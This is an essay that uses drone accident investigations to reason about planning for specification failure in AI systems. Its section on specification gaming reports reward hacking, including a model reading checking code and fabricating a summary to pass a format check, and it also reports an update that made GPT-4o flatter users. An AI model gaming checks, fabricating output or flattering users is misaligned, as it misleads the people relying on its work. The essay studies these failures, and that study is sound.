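# What consumer drone failures show about planning for specification failure in deployed AI systems

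## How drones handle lost links and boundaries, and what specification failure means

A consumer drone is a small aircraft, typically with four propellers, that a person flies from the ground, usually for photography or fun. For more than a decade, these drones have had two kinds of automatic safeguard. One flies the drone back if it loses its radio connection to the pilot. The other tries to keep it from entering or leaving an area marked on a map. Both sometimes fail, and official accident investigations provide a public record of how.

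The record of consumer drone failures is useful to people who plan for failures in AI systems. Anyone who lets an AI system work with little supervision has to decide in advance what it will do when its instructions turn out to be wrong, and how far it can get before somebody notices. Drone makers have had to make both decisions for aircraft that fly over streets. Which of their practices would work for AI systems, and under what conditions?

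### Flying a quadcopter

The Phantom 4, made by the Chinese company DJI, is a fairly typical consumer drone. After one hit an Army helicopter in 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, described the aircraft in its *Aviation Investigation Final Report* as about 13 inches across, weighing three pounds at takeoff and able to fly for 28 minutes. The pilot holds a remote controller and attaches a phone or tablet that runs an app. Commands travel to the aircraft over a radio connection called the control link. The aircraft sends back video and flight data, so the app can show a map and the camera's view. A small onboard computer called the flight controller turns the commands into motor speeds.

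To hover in one place, a drone's flight controller needs a position from a satellite receiver and a heading from a magnetic compass. If the drone drifts two metres east, the software can correct the error only if it has the right heading. Without both readings, the drone drifts with the wind. DroneDJ's *UK drone crash leads to safety recommendations for pilots* (2020) describes a DJI Matrice M600 Pro, a professional drone, that had climbed to about 65 feet over a construction site when a GPS-compass error switched it to a mode that requires manual flight. It drifted out of sight and crashed in a residential neighbourhood. Drone pilots call this a flyaway, meaning that the aircraft leaves the intended area and the pilot cannot bring it back.

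### When the control link breaks

Distance, a building or radio interference can break the control link. The drone is then in a state of lost link and must act without commands. The usual response is return-to-home, an automatic mode in which the drone flies to a stored position and lands. That stored position is the home point, normally the place of takeoff. The details vary by model, but a typical sequence goes like this:

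1. **Timeout.** A moment's silence on the radio is normal, so the software waits. DJI Wanda, an administrator on DJI's user forum, quotes a manual that sets the wait at three seconds; for the older Mavic Pro, DJI allowed 20 seconds when the pilot used Wi-Fi. The assumption is that nothing bad happens meanwhile. On PX4, an open-source autopilot, the aircraft keeps following the last stick position until the time runs out, which is why PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* recommends a short setting.
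2. **Hover.** The drone stops and holds its place, for ten seconds in the manual that DJI Wanda quotes. This gives the link a chance to recover and the pilot a chance to step in. It assumes working satellite positioning and a working compass.
3. **Climb.** If the drone is below a set return height, it rises to it. If it is already higher, it stays where it is. The assumption is that the set height clears every building, tree and crane on the way back, and that nothing hangs overhead.
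4. **Flight to the home point.** Some models fly straight there and some retrace their route. This step assumes the most: a home point that exists and is correct, continued positioning, enough battery, enough speed to beat the wind, and a clear path.
5. **Landing.** The drone descends and the motors stop. Somebody has to have left the landing place free, and it has to be a place where a landing is still wanted, which is doubtful if the pilot took off from a boat.

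If the link comes back on the way, the pilot can usually cancel the return and take over.

Designers have added further fallbacks for when these assumptions fail. If the satellite signal weakens during a return, the consumer Mini 2 hovers for a while and then lands where it is, according to its manual from DJI (2021). PX4 has more fallbacks. When an autonomous flight loses its position estimate, the software attempts a return if it still has a valid global position and home point, then a landing if it has at least a local estimate, and finally a plain descent, which needs no position at all. Each successive fallback needs less sensor data and gives less control over where the aircraft comes down. Newer hardware depends less on satellites. DJI advertises that its Mini 5 Pro can memorise its route in good light and fly back without them.

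A low battery triggers a separate sequence, whether or not the link is intact. PX4's recommended setting has the drone fly home at one charge level and land immediately at a lower one, wherever it is. When two fallbacks apply at once, PX4 uses the more severe one, so a drone flying home can land before it gets there. PX4 can also compare the flying time left with the time needed to get home, and turn the drone back earlier when home is far away. With an ordinary battery sensor, PX4 needs the battery's capacity to estimate the flying time left, but the default value for capacity is "not set". If no capacity is entered, the early return never starts and no warning appears.

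### Geofences and kill switches

A geofence is a boundary that exists only as coordinates in software. The simplest version on PX4 is a cylinder around the home point with a maximum radius and height. More complex ones use polygons to keep the drone inside a field or out of an airport.

An advisory geofence only warns the pilot. An enforcing geofence refuses commands or takes control of the drone. It can prevent the motors from starting inside a forbidden zone, reject a route that crosses the boundary, or make the drone hover or turn back at the boundary. A terminating geofence shuts off the motors and may deploy a parachute. PX4 offers all three, but its developers disable termination by default because it is dangerous. A product can combine these kinds of geofence. DJI's 2017 system had four types of zone, some of which only displayed a warning, while others limited flight until a user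 with a verified account unlocked them. DJI still described the whole system as "advisory only" and left pilots to check official sources.

Even an enforcing geofence can let a drone overshoot the boundary. PX4's ordinary geofence acts only after the drone has crossed it, and a moving drone needs room to stop. With speed *v* and braking deceleration *a*, the nominal stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*). A quadcopter flying at 12 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared travels another 24 metres, without allowing for a tailwind or position error. PX4's development version therefore adds an inner boundary with a milder response, so that the drone can hover when it crosses the inner boundary and shut down only if it also crosses the outer one. If the pilot sends the drone to a point on the map, the software checks whether the point lies inside the fence but not whether the path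 to it does. All of these fences also depend on a position estimate, and an error in that estimate effectively shifts the boundary.

A kill switch ends a drone's flight by cutting the motors. According to the PX4 documentation, when the pilot flips the switch, "the vehicle will start to fall!" The pilot has five seconds to reverse the decision, after which the consequences depend on what is below the drone.

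### Specification failure and its neighbours

A specification is the set of goals, limits and assumptions about the world that people give a system, in code, data, training or instructions. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's CSET, explains that in machine learning the core of a specification is often an objective function, the quantity that training optimises. Specification failure happens when a system does what people set it up to do, but the result is bad because a goal, limit or assumption was wrong or missing.

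Suppose a pilot sets the return height to 30 metres and a 40-metre crane stands on the route home. The link drops, the drone climbs to 30 metres, and with obstacle sensing off it flies into the crane. Replacing every part would not prevent another crash, because the return height would still be too low. In an AI example from April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The training worked, but towards the wrong goal. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

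Component failure is different because something breaks. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated a Parrot Anafi USA, a small quadcopter for professional users, that repeatedly lost control over Fareham before it hit trees. The AAIB (2021) said the glue between two halves of a propeller arm may have failed. The AI equivalent is a server that crashes halfway through a job.

In misuse, a person uses a working system in a way they should not. The pilot in the 2017 helicopter collision had deliberately flown his Phantom 4 about 2.5 miles away, far out of sight, and was watching only a map. The NTSB found that the drone had operated as expected and attributed the collision to the pilot. Someone who has a chatbot write a convincing fraudulent letter is also misusing a working system. But misuse does not fully explain the collision. The pilot had pressed the return-to-home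 button about a minute earlier, and the drone was flying home, using a function that relied on a clear path, when it hit the helicopter.

The last related kind of failure is poor skill. At Henley in 2021, a police search pilot with about three and a half hours of flying experience pressed return-to-home on another Anafi USA, and the drone did not come back. AAIB's *Parrot Anafi USA* (2021) notes that the aircraft could still respond to manual control, but the log records no attempt to fly it by hand after that. The equivalent with an AI agent might be a manager who approves a database command without being able to read it.

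Real accidents are often hard to classify as a bug, a specification failure or an operator's mistake. In Brixton in 2018, a professional Aeryon Skyranger took off into wind above its maker's limits and could not hold its position. A position warning combined with an automatic attempt to return home and land then triggered what the AAIB calls a software error, and the drone received a command to land when it was not over its home position. This was a bug if the programmers had ruled that out and the code did it anyway, but a specification failure if nobody had thought about the combination. The operator could also have checked the wind limit before takeoff.

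### Specification gaming

AI researchers use a related but narrower term, "specification gaming". In 2018 Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind collected cases in a post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, and reserved the term for clear hacks rather than poor solutions. The standard definition, from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

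Those early cases mostly came from games and simulators, during training. Recent work applies the term to trained models in use, and often treats "reward hacking" as a synonym. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) does so, and distinguishes a flawed score from an environment with too few constraints, though it concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. The distinction matters because the repair is to change the goal in the first case and to tighten the constraints in the second. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. In one of its eight settings, the model must complete a batch of tasks, but the file that should describe one of them is empty, and the prompt mentions that the check will look only for an answer in the right format.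 Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Every model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Several of those models are now old, but the cause the paper identifies, reinforcement learning for reasoning, is still current. In four pairs of models, it raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

How often reward hacking happens depends heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites results from the evaluation group METR, which found it in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks.

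Specification gaming is thus one form of specification failure, but the drone that hits the crane is not an example of it. Return-to-home follows a fixed sequence and does not search, so a drone runs into a gap in its specification only by bad luck. An AI agent does search, and *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that this is what has changed. Software has long had gaps in its requirements and its models of the environment, but agents exploit them systematically and try variations far faster than people can, without needing any intent to deceive.

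### Fallback, containment and the trouble with noticing

A fallback is what a system does automatically when normal operation can no longer be trusted, such as a drone's return-to-home or a driverless car's stop at the roadside. Containment limits where a system can go or what it can affect, whatever its objective. A geofence does this for a drone, and the nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it away from real outside systems. In practice, fallbacks and containment work together. A drone that reaches a geofence may respond with return-to-home, and aviation engineers have a version called run-time assurance, in which a simple trusted monitor takes over from a complex controller near a safety limit. But a fallback requires a sign that something has gone wrong, while a geofence requires only the drone's position and a correctly placed boundary.

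The main doubt about this comparison is that a wrong objective is harder to detect than a lost link. When a link is lost, the signal stops and a timer runs out, though someone still has to set up the receiver to report the loss. A wrong objective usually produces no such signal, because the system is doing well by that objective's own measure. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports that offline tests missed the flattery in the GPT-4o update before its release. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a trial had rated it well, and the company launched it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the release to April 25 and the start of the withdrawal to April 28. The previous version was available as a working fallback the whole time, but nothing triggered it for three days, and user complaints eventually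 exposed the fault.

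## Return-to-home with a wrong or missing home point: Ballina 2016 and Henley 2021

On 27 September 2016, a helicopter drone lost its control link during a test flight at Lighthouse Beach in Ballina, on the coast of New South Wales. Unlike the fallback in the GPT-4o case, which was sound but never triggered, the drone's return-to-home function switched on as designed but sent it towards a point in the Coral Sea about 1,200 km to the north. An extensive search failed to find the drone.

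The aircraft was a Vapor 55, a 25 kg professional drone made by Pulse Aerospace. It was used to look for sharks, according to sUAS News' *Little Ripper has a day out, shark spotting drone flies away* (2017). The pilot flew it with a joystick and a laptop that served as the ground control station. The laptop's records survived, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) used them to trace the error, as reported in *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017).

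### How one map reference moved the home point

The pilot planned the flight in Google Earth on a separate computer, placing markers at the north-western and south-eastern corners of the flying area. The pilot copied a picture of this map to the ground station on a USB stick, then had to georeference it by entering the latitude and longitude of both markers. The software used those two points to work out the coordinates of everything else in the picture. The pilot then dragged icons onto the picture for the start, the home point and the waypoints, the places the drone would visit on an automatic flight.

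Ballina lies at about 28.8° south, but the software's default for latitude was north. The north-western marker was correct, but the south-eastern one had a northern latitude.

Suppose the digits were right and only the hemisphere was wrong. The picture then ran from 28.8° south at one marker to 28.8° north at the other, which made a stretch of beach about 6,400 km long. An icon placed a fraction *f* of the way down would get a latitude of roughly −28.8 + 57.6*f* degrees, counting south as negative. The stored home point was at 17.2° south, so its icon must have been about a fifth of the way down. Any icon in the lower half would end up north of the equator, and the ATSB did find four waypoints there. The longitudes were unaffected, which is why the home point lay almost due north of the beach. (The ATSB gives the distance as about 1,200 km, though its own coordinates put it nearer 1,285 km.)

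On the screen, nothing looked wrong. The icons still sat on the beach, exactly where the pilot had put them.

### Seven minutes of normal flight

The helicopter took off at about 9:10 a.m. Its start position was correct because its own satellite receiver supplied it. About 30 seconds later it entered manual mode, and for the next seven minutes it flew under joystick control, which uses neither the waypoints nor the home point. If the pilot had started the automatic mission instead, the helicopter would have headed for a wrong waypoint while the link was still working.

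When the link broke, the helicopter turned for home and stopped responding to the joystick. The manufacturer told the ATSB that the right response was a "hold" or "manual" command from the laptop. The pilot reported trying "hold" without success, but the laptop had no record of the command. Either command would have needed a working link to reach the aircraft. The ATSB could not determine why the signal had failed.

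The ATSB gives two figures for the delay before the helicopter turned for home. Its press release and the investigation report's account of the flight both give 30 seconds. Later in the report, the ATSB states that the system waits 10 seconds in automatic mode and 2 seconds in manual mode, and that it waited 2 seconds on this flight. The ATSB does not reconcile the figures. The home point was wrong whichever figure is correct, but the discrepancy makes Ballina a poor source for how long a pilot has to react before a fallback starts.

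### Why the crew's checks missed it

According to the pilot, both the pilot and an observer checked every waypoint before the flight, including its latitude and longitude. The ATSB does not explain how they missed four waypoints in the wrong hemisphere. The error in the home point was easy to miss because the hemisphere letter, S, was correct and the longitude was almost exactly right. Only the latitude number was wrong, at 17 instead of 28. The picture also had coordinates printed on it, but these were part of the image and had no connection to the values the software was using. The manufacturer's pre-flight procedure included a step to verify the home point for lost communication, but according to the operator, the manual gave no further detail on how to do that.

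Another screen on the ground station, the "flight plan" tab, would have made the error obvious. It showed the distance and duration of the planned mission, and for a route that started at Ballina and crossed the equator, the distance would have been more than 3,000 km. The tab also had a measuring tool for checking the size of the map. But the operator's pre-flight procedures did not include the tab. Checking the distance would have been better than rereading coordinates, because an error in a number like 17.222395 is much harder to notice than a beach flight thousands of kilometres long.

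### A check the software could have made

Software could have caught this error before take-off with simple arithmetic. The Vapor 55 could fly for at most 60 minutes, so it would have had to fly at 1,200 km/h to reach a home point 1,200 km away. A later data sheet, AeroVironment's *VAPOR 55 All-Electric Helicopter UAS* (2019), lists its speed limit as 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h.

The software could refuse to start the motors if the distance from the drone to its home point is greater than its top speed multiplied by its endurance. At Ballina, the distance was about 1,200 km and the limit would have been 54 km. The start position and the home point were both available before take-off, and top speed and endurance are fixed properties of the aircraft.

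Other developers already limit such distances. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, lets users store alternative landing places called rally points. ArduPilot's *Rally Points* describes a setting that makes the drone ignore rally points that are too far away, in case the user has stored some for several flying fields. If they are all too far away, the drone flies to its home point, which the setting does not check. The mapping app from Pix4D will not start a mission if the home point is more than 150 metres from the centre of the planned flight. A post on the forum of the drone app Litchi, *Drone Start Point*, mentions a limit of 1,000 metres between the drone and the home point. PX4 has relaxed its limit on a related distance, the one between the home point and the first waypoint. According to an older version of PX4's *Mission Mode*, the mission would not start if this distance was too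 great. According to the current *Mission Mode (Fixed-Wing)*, the user gets a warning and can start anyway.

A limit based on range catches only gross errors, so a home point 5 km away in the middle of a town would pass. A limit of a few hundred metres would catch more mistakes, but it would also block pilots with a good reason to land elsewhere, and Pix4D lets users switch its limit off. When the distance is possible but odd, asking the pilot to confirm the home point on a map seems better than refusing to fly.

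### Was there a good reason to keep the default?

The manufacturer told the ATSB that users could not change the default from north to south, and that changing it might cause problems with pre-flight checks. Presumably the worry is that pilots will stop checking a field if its default is usually right. This is reasonable, since a laptop set to south for Australia and later used in Texas could cause the same accident in reverse. But the argument relies on pilots catching the error when they check, and at Ballina they did not.

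Airline crews miss such errors too. In March 2015 the captain of an AirAsia X airliner at Sydney, with 22,580 flying hours, typed the aircraft's longitude as 15° 19.8′ east instead of 151° 9.8′ east. This put its starting position more than 11,000 km away, near Cape Town. The first officer checked the entries and did not notice the error. After take-off the aircraft turned towards the departure path of a parallel runway, and it eventually landed in Melbourne. According to the ATSB's *Data entry and navigational issues involving Airbus A330-343X, 9M-XXM*, Airbus had since 2013 offered an optional upgrade that compares the typed position with the satellite position and rejects the typed one if they disagree. This aircraft did not have it. When the ATSB reported, about 46% of the 515 affected aircraft had the upgrade, and Airbus was receiving about two reports of such errors a year from the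 rest.

So the manufacturer's reason counts against replacing one fixed default with another, but not against a comparison with the aircraft's own position or leaving the hemisphere blank so that the pilot has to choose. The actions the manufacturer reported after the accident were all about training and outreach. The operator improved its checklists and looked into fitting tracking devices. In its safety message, the ATSB went further and called for drone systems that make such errors less likely and also detect and correct them.

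### Henley: no home point at all

The drone at Henley-on-Thames, in England, had no home point. On the night of 3 April 2021, an officer from Thames Valley Police (ITV, *Drone lost by police officer found the next day in children's playground*, 2021) was flying a Parrot Anafi USA, a professional quadcopter, over a quarry during a search. The officer was an inexperienced pilot and never tried to fly the drone back by hand.

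Parrot analysed the log for the AAIB. The drone took off 37 seconds after the officer switched it on, before it had a satellite fix. It never got one, so it could not store its take-off point as the home point. The drone was hovering about 120 metres away when the officer noticed mist and found its light harder to see. He was no longer sure which way it was facing. After 3 minutes and 53 seconds of flight he pressed return-to-home, but the drone did not come back. The log contains four more presses, and he recalled that at least one was meant to cancel the command. Two minutes after the first press the link broke, and the wind carried the drone away. A broken link normally starts an automatic return on this model, but the drone could not do this without a home point.

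The drone landed automatically and turned up undamaged the next day in a playground about 5 km to the north. Landing was the one fallback that still worked, because it does not need a home point, but nobody could control where the drone came down.

The missing fix also made the drone harder to fly. Parrot's *ANAFI USA FreeFlight 6 USA User Guide* (2024) warns that the aircraft may drift at night without a fix. The fault that disabled return-to-home therefore made the pilot more likely to need it.

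Parrot deliberately allows take-off without a fix so that people can fly indoors. Its guide recommends waiting for a fix at night and, if none arrives on the ground, hovering until one does. The officer at Henley might have hovered for the whole flight if he had followed this advice. A strict rule against taking off without a fix could have kept him on the ground during a police search.

Parrot told the AAIB that the app would have displayed alerts about the missing satellite signal. But a pilot with little experience may not realise that return-to-home needs that signal. A message saying that return-to-home was unavailable would have been clearer. It would also have been easy to provide, since software can easily detect a missing home point. A wrong home point is harder to detect because it looks like any other pair of coordinates.

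### Stored values that normal flight does not test

In both cases, the problem with the home point stayed hidden until the drone had to return. Only the fallback uses this stored value, so a normal flight of any length is no evidence that it is right. The crew of the airliner at Sydney made much the same kind of mistake as the pilot at Ballina, but the error became apparent soon after take-off because the navigation system was already using the wrong longitude.

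One solution is to take the home point from data that the drone is already using. ArduPilot's *RTL Mode* explains that the home point is wherever the copter was when the pilot armed it, so nobody has to type it in. This would have prevented the Ballina accident, since the system already had the correct start position. But if an ArduPilot copter takes off without a GPS fix and gets one in the air, it stores its position at that moment as home. DroneXL's *When your DJI drone mistakes return to home* (2025) describes the same problem with DJI's drones. If the pilot takes off too soon, the drone sets its home point wherever it is when it has found around 15 or 16 satellites. The software then has no missing home point to warn about, even though the one it recorded is wrong.

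Checking the home point on the screen may not be enough either. In February 2020, a DJI Inspire 2, a professional camera drone, hit a concrete structure at a London construction site. This probably happened because the drone had not set its home point correctly, although the home point looked correct to the pilot, according to a summary of the AAIB's investigation in *Accident and Serious Incident Reports*.

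A more reliable test is to use return-to-home briefly at the start of a flight. After Henley, the police operator added a checklist step to confirm the home point and, if time permits, try the function. If the pilot at Ballina had tried it while the link was working, the helicopter would have flown north within the pilot's sight, and the pilot could have taken over with the "manual" command.

A short trial tests the home point but not everything else that a return depends on. The aircraft may still be unable to make the trip, as happened at Poole in 2020. Pressing the button also doesn't test the software that runs only when the link breaks. The ATSB's *Collision with terrain involving Lockheed Martin Stalker XE VTOL UAS* (2017) describes an accident a month after Ballina in which an error in such software overrode the drone's automatic return. Testing that software requires cutting the link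 on purpose, preferably where a flyaway would do no harm.

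## Return-to-home that the aircraft could not carry out: Poole 2020

On 19 November 2020 a police drone flew away over Poole, on the south coast of England. It had a home point and satellite positioning, and return-to-home engaged while the link was still working. But the drone kept moving away from home because the wind was faster than it could fly.

The aircraft was a DJI Matrice M210, a professional quadcopter that weighs up to 6 kg. The pilot had 14 hours of flying experience, five of them on this type, and worked with an observer who held a second controller. A weather app had forecast a wind of 24 mph from the north-west at 400 feet. The police operation's target was 500 metres to the south-east, so the drone flew out with the wind behind it and would have to fly back against it.

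### Eleven minutes over Poole

The AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022) reconstructs the flight from the logs of the aircraft and its controller.

| Time after take-off | Height | Distance from pilot | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:24 | 266 ft | – | One of the two batteries disconnects |
| 0:48 | 325 ft | 181 m | First wind warning, at 22.4 mph |
| 1:11 | – | – | Second wind warning, at 26.8 mph, in the same words |
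| 6:37 | 393 ft | 552 m | Drone drifts downwind at 7 mph with no pilot input |
| 7:00 | 393 ft | 633 m | Return-to-home engages, without progress |
| 8:28 | 232 ft | 806 m | Control link breaks |
| 10:05 | 297 ft | – | Automatic landing begins |
| 11:17 | 3 ft | – | Descent ends and motors stop |

The pilot had probably not pushed the first battery fully into place. When it disconnected, the app displayed a message to land as soon as possible and check the battery, but he remembered only something about a battery communication error. Messages disappeared from the screen after a few seconds and came with no sound. The charge reading for the disconnected battery stayed at 97% for the rest of the flight.

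The flight controller used a different figure, which the app did not show. It calculated that the total charge had dropped from 97% to 48%, so it limited how far the drone could tilt. A quadcopter moves forward by leaning forward, so this reduced its top speed. Based on the log, the limit was probably about 15 degrees, instead of the normal 25. The manual did not mention this restriction, and neither the pilot nor the police force knew about it. DJI told the AAIB that the restriction was for flight safety, but could not provide the charge level that triggers it, the exact angle or the resulting top speed.

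Both wind warnings read "High Wind Velocity. Fly with caution." The pilot took this to mean he could continue, which the AAIB considered reasonable, although the second warning marked the manufacturer's wind limit. DJI's *Matrice 200 Series User Manual* (2018) gives that limit as 12 metres per second (26.8 mph) in its specifications, but its flying advice rules out anything above 10 metres per second (22.4 mph). Under the lower limit, the forecast alone was enough reason not to fly.

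### How fast the drone could fly

At 6:37 the recorded wind was 33 mph and the drone was drifting backwards at 7 mph while leaning 13 degrees into the wind. Its speed through the air was therefore about 33 − 7 = 26 mph. (The drone has no wind gauge. Its software estimates airspeed from the tilt and motor speeds and works out the wind from that, so all of these figures share any error in the estimate.)

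By a rough calculation, the aircraft's top speed at the restricted tilt of 15 degrees was about 27 mph. In steady level flight, the horizontal part of the thrust balances air resistance. That thrust grows with the tangent of the tilt angle *θ*, and air resistance grows roughly with the square of the speed. The manual lists a top speed of 35.8 mph at 25 degrees, so the top speed at other angles is about 35.8 × √(tan *θ* / tan 25°). At 30 degrees, the limit in the faster "sport" mode, the formula gives 40 mph, and the manual lists 40.3.

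The restricted drone's top speed was almost exactly the wind speed that set off the second warning. When the first warning appeared, the drone could still have flown the 181 metres home in about a minute and a half. The second warning used the same words, although by then the drone could do little more than hold its position.

An unrestricted drone would have done better, but would still have struggled in the strongest wind. DJI's website gave the drone's top speed as 38 mph, slightly higher than the figure in the manual. Against the 33 mph wind at 6:37, the drone would have moved towards home at 3 to 5 mph. In the strongest recorded wind, 39 mph, it would have been blown backwards at 1 to 3 mph in normal mode and gained about 1 mph in sport mode. But the wind mostly stayed between 25 and 35 mph. The AAIB concluded that a drone capable of 38 mph would not have drifted away, and that one capable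 of 35.8 mph would have made progress for some of the time.

The time needed to fly home against a wind is *d*/(*v* − *w*), where *d* is the distance, *v* the drone's airspeed and *w* the wind speed. It grows without limit as the wind speed approaches the drone's top speed. Even if the forecast of 24 mph had been right, the restriction would have made the trip back from the target take about six minutes instead of about a minute and a half.

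The flight controller already had the distance and an estimate of the wind, and it was enforcing the tilt limit itself. Software could compare the time needed to return with the flying time left, as PX4 can, and warn the pilot before the return became impossible. The M210's manual describes a low-battery return that starts earlier when the drone is higher or farther away, but it does not mention wind.

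### Other ways home that needed the same speed

The pilot had set a maximum distance of 500 metres in the app. According to the manual, a drone outside this radius "will fly back within range automatically" if the satellite signal is strong. The software can ignore commands to fly past the limit, but it cannot stop the wind from carrying the drone there, and the drone can fly back against the wind only if its airspeed is greater than the wind speed. At Poole the drone was more than 300 metres past the limit when the link broke.

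Return-to-home failed for the same reason. In the 88 seconds between activation and the loss of the link, the drone went from 633 to 806 metres away, averaging about 4 mph in the wrong direction. The pilot reported pressing the button several times before the function seemed to engage. On this model a second press cancels the return, so a pilot who sees no movement and presses again may switch it off. The AAIB does not say whether this happened.

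The pilot then switched to sport mode, as the force's emergency procedure suggested. He expected a top speed of 51 mph, but that figure applied to an M210 with one camera mount, and his had two. The tilt limit also applied in sport mode, so the drone gained no speed, but the switch cancelled return-to-home. Neither the pilot nor the observer could restart it, and the AAIB gives no technical reason. DJI's *Matrice 200 User Manual* (2018), for a sister model, lists functions that do not work in sport mode, such as obstacle sensing, but return-to-home is not among them. The police procedure put sport mode before return-to-home, so a pilot who followed it in order might have found that the return would not start.

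The loss of the link should have triggered another automatic return, which again needed more speed than the drone had. The drone had risen 65 feet by the time the automatic landing began, perhaps because a return starts with a climb. Climbing usually takes a drone into stronger wind.

During its automatic landing, the drone hit the wall of a house and came to rest on a first-floor balcony. A pilot can normally slow or steer this model's automatic landing, but only while the link to the drone is working. Nobody was hurt, though the AAIB noted that the propellers could have seriously injured anyone on the balcony.

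### One loose battery and two protective rules

A common-cause failure occurs when one fault disables both the normal system and its safeguard. At Poole, a loose battery left the aircraft without the speed the pilot needed to fly it back manually, and every automatic return method needed that speed too. Bad position data can also cause this kind of failure. The AAIB reported that return-to-home also did not respond when an M600 Pro flew away after a GPS-compass error at Wallsend in 2019.

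The battery fault slowed the drone indirectly, through a protective rule that limited tilt when the available charge fell. In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023) discuss this kind of problem, in which independently developed software features interact in ways nobody anticipated.

DJI had good reason to protect the power supply. The AAIB found that a battery firmware problem stopped all four motors of an M210 for about a second in Jersey in 2017, and the drone crashed. After further reports of power loss in flight, DJI (2018) added safeguards that could send a drone home or land it when a battery reading looked doubtful, and warned pilots that some of these responses might be "early and unexpected". A month later, DJI acknowledged in its *TB50 & TB55 User Guideline* (2018) that false alarms had caused some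 early returns and landings, and announced a correction. An overcautious wind alarm could also cause unnecessary automatic landings, which are dangerous in the wrong place.

The usual way to settle a conflict between features is to rank them and follow the higher-ranked one. Chu and colleagues object that this can be unsafe when both matter, and propose relaxing one or both requirements just enough for them to coexist. In their example, a drone carrying an organ for transplant has to land when its battery falls below 10%, which would leave the organ undelivered. The software could lower the threshold to 5%, or slow the drone and lower the threshold only to 8%. They built a prototype on PX4 and tested it in simulation.

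At Poole, a compromise would have worked only if it came early. The same rough formula gives an airspeed of about 32 mph at a tilt of 20 degrees. That would have been enough to bring the drone home in the wind at the second warning, but not in the 33 mph wind at 6:37. Someone would also have had to notice the conflict in advance. The tilt limit and return-to-home never issued contradictory commands, so a check for contradictions would have found nothing. The developers would have needed to write down that returning against the wind requires an airspeed greater than the wind speed.

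### Recommendations and replies

The AAIB asked DJI to tell pilots to land when the wind exceeds the limit, add a sound to safety messages, and explain the tilt restriction in the manual. The AAIB's *UAS DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2024) records DJI's replies. DJI answered the first two requests by saying that the aircraft was long out of production, the apps were outdated and an update would be "technically very challenging". It never answered the third, which only required editing a document. The AAIB rated all three outcomes "Not Adequate" and pointed out that the DJI GO 4 app was still available and was the only practical way to warn pilots.

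DJI's newer Matrice 300 displays the wind speed, and its motors will not start until a safety clip holds the batteries in place. People who still fly the M210 got neither improvement.

DJI had also been slow to answer questions during the investigation. According to the AAIB's *DJI Matrice 200 V1, UAS* (2022), which concerns an earlier accident, DJI wrote in June 2021 that it had introduced a process for supporting investigators. The AAIB sent follow-up questions about Poole that July, and DJI had still not answered all of them in December.

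A fourth recommendation went to the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), whose guidance normally treated a drone 500 metres away as within the pilot's sight. At that distance, an M210 looks as big as a 0.4 by 0.3 mm mark on a page held at reading distance. The AAIB wanted pilots to show that they could land from wherever they were flying without video or telemetry. The final wording, in the CAA's *DJI Matrice M210 v1*, is narrower and only rules out controlling the drone solely by video or telemetry.

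More relevant to Poole, the CAA now also advises pilots to plan for failures that "may remove the RTH option" and to keep choosing emergency landing sites during the flight. If the pilot at Poole had already chosen a site, he might have landed the drone while he still had a link to it.

### Brixton: a rare combination with a single cause

Before the 2018 Brixton accident, the manufacturer had already corrected the software error involved, but the drone did not have the corrected version. The AAIB's *Aeryon Skyranger R60, SR9112798* (2019) describes a night flight in which the professional quadcopter climbed to about 50 metres and began to drift. The ground station displayed a strong-wind message with two options, "Home and Land" and "Ignore". The pilot chose neither, so the drone began a return automatically. Because the drone was also failing to hold its position, the return triggered the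 error, and the software treated the current position as home and started landing at once. The drone had drifted out of sight over a five-storey building. It lost its link, hit a treetop and broke apart on the ground about 30 metres from where it had taken off.

Aeryon had known about the error since December 2016. It finished a correction in June 2017 but did not release it until 8 January 2018, ten days before the accident. The company knew of one other case in operation and believed the necessary conditions were too rare for the delay to pose an undue risk.

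That judgement may have overlooked how the conditions were related. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning of this kind and a failure to hold position each occur on one flight in 100. If the two were independent, they would coincide on one flight in 10,000. But strong wind causes both, so they could coincide on nearly one flight in 100.

The police force at Poole could not have learned of the tilt limit from the manual, and the operator at Brixton did not know about the error or the update. The operator did not own the drone, and the reseller no longer represented Aeryon. Aeryon said the operator had an account for online updates, but the operator said it had no access. The drone was too light to need certification, so no authority supervised how Aeryon handled the fault. The operator later added software checks to its maintenance and lowered its wind limits. The lower limits address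 a problem the update would not have solved, since the AAIB thought even a correct return would have been difficult in that wind.

### Mount Disappointment: a hover with a time limit

Drones often respond to a lost link by hovering first, but the Lockheed Martin Stalker XE that crashed at Mount Disappointment, Australia, on 24 October 2016 could not safely hover for long. This professional drone used four rotors to take off vertically, then flew like an aeroplane. It normally spent less than a minute climbing and switching to forward flight. The ATSB reports that the wiring was designed to supply climb power for two minutes and that the system had passed a three-minute test.

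The drone climbed into a blind spot directly above the ground antenna and lost its link 1 minute and 20 seconds after launch. Two seconds later, the software commanded it to return to the launch point, descend and land. One second after that, a coding error produced another command, which kept the drone hovering and prevented the operator from controlling it.

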